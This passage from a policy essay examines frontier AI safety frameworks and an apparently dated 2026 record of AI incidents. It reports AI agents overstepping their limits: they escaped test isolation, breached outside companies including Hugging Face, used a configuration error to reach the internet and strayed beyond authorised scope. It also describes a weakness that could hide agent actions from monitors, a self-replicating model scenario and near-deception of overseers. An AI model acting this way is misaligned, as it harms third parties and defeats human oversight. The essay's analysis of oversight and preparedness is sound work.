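| Cyberattacks, High | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| Cyberattacks, Critical | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
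| Self-improvement, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| Self-improvement, Critical | It outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt development, as above |

OpenAI puts important new models through automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Staff report the results to a group of senior employees, who can ask experts for deeper tests before making a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI treats test results as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

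A high score therefore isn't decisive, and the people who interpret it work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI also had not specified the most important response, the safeguards for Critical models, and expected to update the framework before it had any such models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, raised the same problem.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for AI that helps people make known chemical or biological weapons and for AI that helps them develop new ones. Two other thresholds cover AI that could carry out sabotage from a trusted position and AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably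 doubled the speed of AI progress. For example, if better hardware and methods normally multiply the effective computing power behind AI models by 9 in a year, doubling the speed would mean multiplying it by 81 (9²), because two years of progress would fit into one.

Anthropic reworded this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic reasons that steady progress is not a sign of a coming explosion. But a company could therefore come to depend on AI for much of its research without reaching the threshold.

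### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model was well below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not install the safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could.

That month, the policy led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the new model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That argument is reasonable, but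 Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were approaching the research threshold. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic still published an analysis of the model's capacity for sabotage, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

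Anthropic previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Its firm promise to delay now covers only models that cross the research threshold, and only in certain circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have adequate safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good.

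Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can do less safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether one developer's pause makes the world safer depends on how the others respond. Suppose five developers each create an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 4.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁵). If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3.9 percent. But if losing its research and example raises each remaining developer's risk to 1.3 percent, the total rises to 5.1 percent. Anthropic's argument holds only if the effect is about this large, and nobody has measured it.

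GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but adds that much depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. The new promise is weak because it lapses when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and because Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

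The policy adds some checks. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks from its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must approve the report.

### Who knew what in July 2026

The most important warnings in the summer of 2026 came from accidents during testing. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cyberattack abilities and had meant to isolate them from outside systems. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained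 the intrusion, according to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece in the Oman Observer by a former head of the American cybersecurity agency.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI later deactivated.

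OpenAI already monitored many of its agents, but not all the tests in which they could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the AI systems its staff used and on its most important training runs, because it thought the risk was highest there. Britain's pandemic planners had made a similar mistake by concentrating on influenza.

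The danger thresholds did not prevent the break-in either. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyberattack capability as High, which was below the level that required it to halt development. The thresholds were based on what a model could do, but the harm also depended on what the agents tried to do and how well the company had isolated them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of these breaches became public only months after they happened, and by then OpenAI's agents had also broken into an outside company. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of cyberattack abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

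OpenAI responded by setting a small trigger of its own in advance. If its new monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause when the evidence is unclear. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and the company pays for this even when nothing goes wrong.

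### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had Critical cyberattack abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

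It is debatable whether this met the framework's requirement to halt development. OpenAI stopped some work but continued the work that met the new rules. It could argue that development could go on because it had now specified the safeguards. But it had written them in a hurry, when a model might already have crossed the threshold, rather than in advance, as it had expected. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

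On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. In tests by experts, the model found unknown flaws in well-protected software and worked out how to exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argued that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The company released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyberattack abilities, but OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later.

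The release came 27 days after the first warning. In its defence, OpenAI cited tests in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This figure may overstate the danger, because OpenAI has other safeguards that could catch these attempts.

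OpenAI also tested whether models would break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. These tests covered the kind of failure that had just occurred, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

### The autumn pauses

On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July the company had taken a week to discover what its agents had done. After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models.

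| What prompted the pause | What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The attack and Astra's test results | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Astra's test results | Work on Astra under weaker security | Until the work met the new rules |
| The September incident | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
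| Safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Still held back in mid-November |

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, got out of their restricted environments and reached the internet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October.

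On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in an outside review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

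OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers designed the system after studying that attack. The September incident is better evidence because they didn't know what the model would do.

The shelved release is another sign that the company would accept a delay. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intended, so a good result for one model evidently did not guarantee the same for the next.

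In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding the model back and now trained its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI had also begun to require safety cases, written arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the announcement, describes a new control system that can halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order.

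### How far the likeness to Silicon Valley Bank goes

When Silicon Valley Bank broke a risk limit, it changed its risk model instead of reducing the risk. OpenAI responded much better when its model reached a limit, using the definition the company had published in April 2025. It publicly announced that the model had reached the limit, then changed how it trained and monitored its models, which took time and computing power.

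The two cases are more alike in who made the decision. At both companies, the people who wanted to go ahead also judged whether the danger was acceptable. OpenAI wrote the safeguards for Critical models after seeing its own results, and concluded within weeks that they were good enough. That conclusion may be right, but OpenAI had not published a standard beforehand that outsiders could use to check it.

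Anthropic's rewrite resembles the bank's change in a different way, because it replaced a promise that might soon have become expensive to keep. Yet Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, whereas the bank's full board apparently never heard about the broken limits. The bank also changed its estimate of the risk, while Anthropic changed what it had promised to do about the risk and now promises to say openly when it is high. Readers of Anthropic's reports can see the danger more easily than the bank's depositors could, though disclosure alone doesn't reduce it.

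Developers have acted on some of these promises and weakened others. Astra's test results led OpenAI to stop some work, strengthen its safeguards and restrict access while it was competing hard for customers. Competition clearly led Anthropic to weaken its policy, since the company gives this as its reason. There is less evidence that competition hurried OpenAI. Its framework allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but the company defended Astra's release by citing its own safeguards.

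The record also covers only a few months and mostly one company, which supplied much of the evidence itself. As far as the companies have disclosed, no pause in their main training work lasted more than a few weeks. Nobody knows whether a developer would keep a promise that required it to stop for a year while a rival overtook it.

### Promises that depend on other developers

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Neither company could take the other two steps alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model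 over safety concerns.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing accidents inside each company and give little indication of how companies, governments and operators of essential services would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, these groups might discuss their response for the first time, or act without knowing what the others intended. Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives, because everyone benefits from better coordination but the developers that slow down or pay for spare capacity bear the cost.

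Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must contribute enough money between them to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty, because they disagree about which abilities would be dangerous and can't tell how the others would respond.

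Suppose a joint pause would cost each developer $2 billion and give it $5 billion worth of safety, but a developer that pauses alone loses $10 billion and gains nothing. If q is the chance that all the others will pause, pausing is worthwhile when:

3q − 10(1 − q) > 0, so q > 77%

A developer that is only 70 percent sure the others will pause should therefore carry on, even though all of them would be better off if they all paused. If they published credible plans to pause, each might become confident enough to stop. If a developer could gain more by racing ahead while the others paused, there would also have to be a penalty for doing so.

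Mengesha proposes a registry of responses to possible crises. Independent experts would write the scenarios, such as a model that has escaped its developer's systems but whose intentions are unclear. Developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might reward good plans with lighter regulation, and participants might put up money that they would lose if they failed to act.

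The Hugging Face attack shows that such a plan could specify whom a victim should call and how quickly a developer must check whether its own agents are responsible. OpenAI could have run that check in the week before it discovered its part in the attack. A plan for sharing information about incidents might also have alerted other developers to Anthropic's earlier breaches, though only after Anthropic had noticed them.

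Nobody has tried the registry, and companies have reasons to resist it. Mengesha expects them to prefer vague commitments, which leave them room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Badly chosen triggers would cause false alarms and lose credibility, and without updates the registry would soon become useless, as Britain's pandemic plans did. But Anthropic's current promises need something like the registry. The company will match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence of what they are, and that evidence now comes largely from what those competitors choose to reveal.

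## What governments can prepare without knowing when or how advanced AI arrives

Many governments decide what to prepare for by using a risk register, a list of possible disasters ranked by their likelihood and the harm they would do. This works tolerably for floods, which happen often enough for officials to estimate their likelihood, but it works badly for advanced AI because nobody can reliably estimate how likely the possible disasters are.

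When officials rank risks by expected loss, the position of an AI accident can depend on which expert they ask. Suppose a severe flood has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year and would do £10 billion of damage, for an expected annual loss of £500 million. An AI accident might do £100 billion of damage. If an expert puts its chance at 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss is £100 million and the accident ranks below the flood. An estimate of 2 percent from another expert would raise the expected loss to £2 billion and move the accident above the flood.

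Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away and risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The paper's sources for these rules date from 2018 and 2021, and the two-year limit may have loosened since. The public register of 2023 used a horizon of five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two for deliberate attacks. Even five years is short. British officials were still working through the lessons of a pandemic exercise more than three years later, so a danger that enters the assessment two years ahead may enter too late. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly, rather than as a possible sudden emergency.

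### Planning from responses instead of forecasts

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, without ranking them by likelihood. Defence ministries have long used this method, called capability-based planning. The team applied it to AI in five steps.

1. Collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The team chose four kinds of danger: loss of control over AI, a small group using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind it picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions have eight possible combinations of answers (2³), and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one.
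2. List what a government might do. Each entry combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The list has 65 entries.
3. Rate every response in every scenario. Raters ask whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether the whole effort would fail without it, how effective it would be, and how much harm it would do.
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, planners count the scenarios in which a response would be at least partly effective and would not do severe harm.
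5. Compare the result with what the state can already do. The team left this step for later, because the answer differs from country to country.

The first step guards against the common bias of planning too heavily around one kind of threat. American officials once based a national list of capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism too.

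In a trial, the team rated 13 of the 65 responses and judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Bringing the right institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only responses able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, bringing institutions together qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model.

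Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 responses at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of working, all 12 would work only 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). A government that has prepared half of them may therefore be little better off than one that has prepared none.

These results are very rough. The researchers rated each response themselves, at most twice, whereas a full exercise would need about 1,800 judgements from each set of raters. They also picked the more severe scenario whenever several fitted, which makes drastic responses look more necessary. Still, the method is well tried. In 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in a similar way, but it had no set of AI scenarios to test them against.

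### Finding and halting a harmful system

One of the team's examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud company. Somebody has to notice the activity and trace it to the model. An official has to decide that this is an emergency, and a body with legal authority has to order the cloud company to cut the model off. Engineers then have to carry out the order and check for copies running elsewhere. If no law names the official or grants the authority, the model will keep running while lawyers argue over who can declare the emergency and who can give the order.

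If an official gave the order after three days instead of one, the task could be far harder. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, one copy would become 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days. A real model would probably spread more slowly, since it would have to pay for its computers or steal access to them.

Responders also have to know what to switch off. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) compares this with a building fire, where firefighters may have clear authority to cut the power. A data centre runs programs for many customers, and its operator may be unable to tell whose AI system is causing the trouble. Shutting down the whole data centre might also cut off a hospital. Jackson wants operators to build ways to stop one system at a time, and wants emergency managers to check before an accident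 whether they have the authority to act.

The same ability would help if thieves stole a model, criminals rented one for cyberattacks, or a company lost track of its own agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026, so it makes sense to plan for the response rather than for one cause.

A government with the power to switch off other people's computers could use it against a newspaper or an opposition party. Legislators could limit each shutdown order to named systems and make it expire within days unless a court extends it. They are more likely to write such limits carefully before an emergency than during one.

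### What plans for a single scenario add

A table of ratings shows which responses matter, but not how a crisis might unfold. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three threats to the United States in detail: loss of control over AI, theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

In their loss-of-control story, an AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold, and competition pushes the company to hand it more of the work. Tests show that the system can nearly deceive its overseers. Some employees are worried about national security but do not know whom in the government to contact. The researchers therefore recommend a hotline staffed by trained people, regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, and inspectors based at the companies. Working through one danger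 in detail can identify preparations that help with others, since a hotline would be just as useful after a theft or a biological threat.

A guide by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research covers only loss of control. They found that people define the term so differently that officials could raise false alarms over small faults or miss early signs of large ones. Their scale runs from events that are easy to contain, through those that are very hard but possible to contain, to human extinction.

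Researchers probably do not yet understand which abilities make a model likely to escape control, but an organisation can still decide where to use an AI system, which tools the system can reach and what it may do with them. A hospital might let a system read its appointment records, for example, but not delete them. Setting such limits does not require a forecast of how capable the next model will be, though a very capable model might persuade staff to relax them.

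Jackson expects frequent AI accidents that fall short of catastrophe. He recommends that power companies, emergency services and other essential operators keep ways of working without AI, even though this costs money. He also argues that preparing is in a government's own interest, because a country that handles accidents well could overtake the one that got advanced AI first.

Better preparation could let a country that gets advanced AI later catch up with one that got it earlier. For example, the leader might gain $100 billion a year from AI and lose $80 billion to accidents, for a net gain of $20 billion. A rival gets the technology five years later, but better preparation cuts its losses by 5 percent, to $76 billion, so it nets $24 billion a year. Its total net gain would match the leader's 30 years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader $95 billion a year, the rival would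 catch up after about ten years. Preparation is therefore a strong competitive advantage only if accidents cancel out most of the gains, or if it reduces the damage by much more than 5 percent.

### Powers, duties and promises in late 2026

By early December 2026, governments had a few legal powers to force AI developers to act or stop, had imposed some legal duties on them, and relied heavily on their promises, which have no legal force.

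| Measure | Kind | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American testing institutes | Promise | Developers let government experts test new models | The institutes cannot demand access |
| EU AI Act | Power and duty | The EU can inspect models, restrict access and impose fines; developers must report serious incidents | Lawyers disagree about models still in testing |
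| California's SB 53 | Duty | Large developers publish safety policies; developers report critical incidents | A narrow definition of loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Applies only from January 2027 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Duty | Employers tell workers when AI influences decisions such as hiring | Does not deal with dangerous models |
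| White House accord | Promise | Six companies set up internal checks and hire outside auditors | No penalty for breaking it |
| US–China incident channel | Promise | Each government can warn the other | No published threshold for a warning |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August, its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

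In November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so a duty to report works best alongside a duty to monitor.

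It is also unclear when the European rules begin to apply. Some lawyers think the law covers only models already on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read it more broadly, but said the EU would apply the rules to a model in testing only if it escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls the Commission's questions an investigation, but Virkkunen described them as a step that might lead to one.

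In the United States, the firmest duties on AI developers come from state law. Stix and colleagues point out that California's law requires developers to report loss of control as a critical incident. But it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, which would exclude most computer break-ins. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

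The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord, which provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

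The accord does not provide a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose who judges it and how. On 3 December, however, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet these deadlines.

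The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). As of mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Without these arrangements, a warning might not lead to any response.

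### Factory towns after 2001

None of these measures would help a bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with an AI system. Preparing for economic shocks requires different tools, and the surge of Chinese imports into the United States shows what happens without them.

The growth in trade with China was no surprise. Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American imports from China rose from about $100 billion in 2000 to $320 billion in 2007. Economists knew that some factories would close, but many expected the workers to move to other industries or places fairly soon.

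In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson checked what had happened in 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They measured how exposed each place was by dividing the national growth in imports among regions, according to where the competing American workers lived:

exposure = Σ (region's share of the industry's national jobs × growth in that industry's imports) ÷ region's workers

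The sum includes all industries. If a region of 200,000 workers has 5 percent of the country's furniture jobs, and furniture imports grow by $10 billion, its exposure from furniture is $2,500 per worker (0.05 × 10 billion ÷ 200,000).

For every extra $1,000 of exposure per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points over a decade, so the furniture region would lose about 1.5 points. The economists also used Chinese exports to other rich countries to make sure they were measuring China's growing strength and not changes in American demand. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese competition.

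Few people moved away from the affected places, and wages fell outside manufacturing too. In 2021 the same economists found that employment in the worst-hit regions was still depressed in 2019, even though the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010.

Comparing regions cannot show the effect on the whole country, because lower prices and new export jobs benefit people everywhere. Some economists have found that growth in service jobs offset much of the national loss, but those jobs were often in other places and went to other people. National forecasts could have been nearly right about the total and still have been no use to a town that depended on making furniture.

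Officials can estimate each region's exposure to AI without knowing when it will arrive, much as a bank can use duration to estimate its loss from a given rise in interest rates. They would need to know which occupations each region depends on and which tasks employers are handing over to AI. The most exposed regions may differ considerably from those hit by Chinese competition. AI may affect office workers in large cities, who have more employers to choose from, or it may affect the same occupation everywhere at once, so that moving does not help.

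### What insurance against job loss needs beforehand

The United States already had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, called Trade Adjustment Assistance, but having it was evidently not enough. Autor and his colleagues found that an extra $1,000 of import exposure per worker raised government payments by about $58 per person. Only about 23 cents of that came from the programme, while more than $8 came from disability insurance.

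One obstacle was that workers had to show they had lost their jobs because of trade. Showing that AI caused a job loss would be even harder, since an employer may introduce a new system, lose a customer and reorganise a department in the same month. Insurance that pays for any involuntary job loss removes the need to prove the cause. It also remains useful in an ordinary recession, even if AI destroys few jobs.

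People have to join an insurance scheme for job loss before they know who will need it. Once translators can see that their work is disappearing, they will rush to buy insurance and plumbers will not, so no insurer could offer translators a price they can afford. A compulsory scheme that starts early lets both groups share the risk while neither can be sure whose work will disappear.

The money is harder to arrange. If 2 percent of insured workers lose their jobs to AI each year and each receives $15,000, the scheme needs annual premiums of $300 per insured worker. If 10 percent lose their jobs in a single year, it needs $1,500 per insured worker, or five years of premiums at once. A government can borrow the difference, but it should decide in advance who will repay the debt, because the companies that gained from AI will have more money to fight a tax afterwards.

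Ordinary unemployment benefit also does little for someone who finds a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered some workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker who went from $60,000 a year to $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year and reach the limit after 15 months. A 2024 study by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that workers eligible for this wage insurance returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. That is encouraging, but wage insurance helps only if there are other jobs to take.

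Benefits can also start automatically. Federal law already provides extra weeks of unemployment benefit when a state's unemployment rate rises far enough, so Congress does not have to agree on an extension during a crisis. This works only if the offices that pay benefits can handle a sudden rush of claims. In 2020, outdated computer systems in several states kept newly unemployed people waiting for weeks. The current trigger also would not help young people who never get a first job, since they usually have no earnings record to claim on. They may be among the first to suffer if AI takes over entry-level office work.

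Jackson regards help for displaced workers as part of a country's strength, because unrest could undo some of the gains from AI. Even someone who expects little unemployment can accept most of these preparations, because most of the money is spent only if people lose their jobs.

### Rules that fix on the wrong danger

Legislators who act early may target the wrong danger and then find the rule hard to remove. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, focused on specific uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Legislators could add them only because the law was still in draft.

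A rule against one danger can make another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies would keep them away from terrorists but also concentrate power in a few hands. OpenAI would profit from wide access to its models, but the trade-off is still real. The essay recommends narrow rules against specific, measurable risks.

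The EU's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators could give a precise definition of the harm because it had already happened to many people. Waiting for such clear evidence was hard on the victims, and waiting for an engineered pandemic before writing rules to prevent one would be indefensible.

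An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule by ending it unless legislators renew it. A useless rule that costs $1 billion a year would cost $3 billion in total if it lapsed after three years, and $15 billion if it had no expiry date and legislators took 15 years to repeal it. But useful measures can lapse too. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new applications in July 2022 because Congress did not renew it.

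The best reply to the objection is that governments can start with measures that do not depend on identifying the danger correctly. The essay lists several, including stronger computer security, monitoring of orders for synthetic DNA, and better AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments. The first two are among the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour, and they also work against attackers who do not use AI.

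Governments can adopt measures that would help whether AI advances slowly or quickly, and that would do little harm if the feared event never came.

| Measure | If AI advances slowly | If AI advances quickly | If the danger never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named lead agencies, a hotline and regular drills | Useful | Useful | Costs some staff time |
| Monitoring and incident reporting by developers | Useful | Useful | Adds costs and paperwork |
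| Computer security, DNA screening and disease detection | Useful | Useful | Still protects against other threats |
| Ways to run essential services without AI | Useful | Useful | Costs money every year, but helps in other breakdowns |
| Local job data and automatic benefits | Useful | Useful | Still helps in recessions |
| Legal power to halt a particular system | Occasionally useful | Possibly decisive | Open to abuse |
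| Retraining for particular occupations | Depends on choosing the right ones | May be out of date before it ends | Wastes money and people's time |
| Restricting the best models to a few users | Gives up benefits | May buy time | Gives up benefits and concentrates power |

The measures in the top five rows pass, and the power to halt a system passes only with strict legal limits. The last two require a better idea of what is coming, but governments can prepare for them by studying which jobs are changing and how to enforce restrictions.

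The table's verdicts are judgements, and Mengesha and colleagues' trial only partly supports them. Only 14 percent of the trial's scenarios fitted the slowest of the British government's five futures, so it provides little evidence about what would be useful if AI advanced slowly.

The test also favours broad measures over decisive ones. A hotline and a lead agency would help in almost any emergency, but they cannot stop a model that is copying itself between data centres. A government that prepared only broad measures would lack the power it needed in the worst case. It can reasonably begin with the cheap, broad measures, as long as it also drafts the law for halting a system and rehearses using it.
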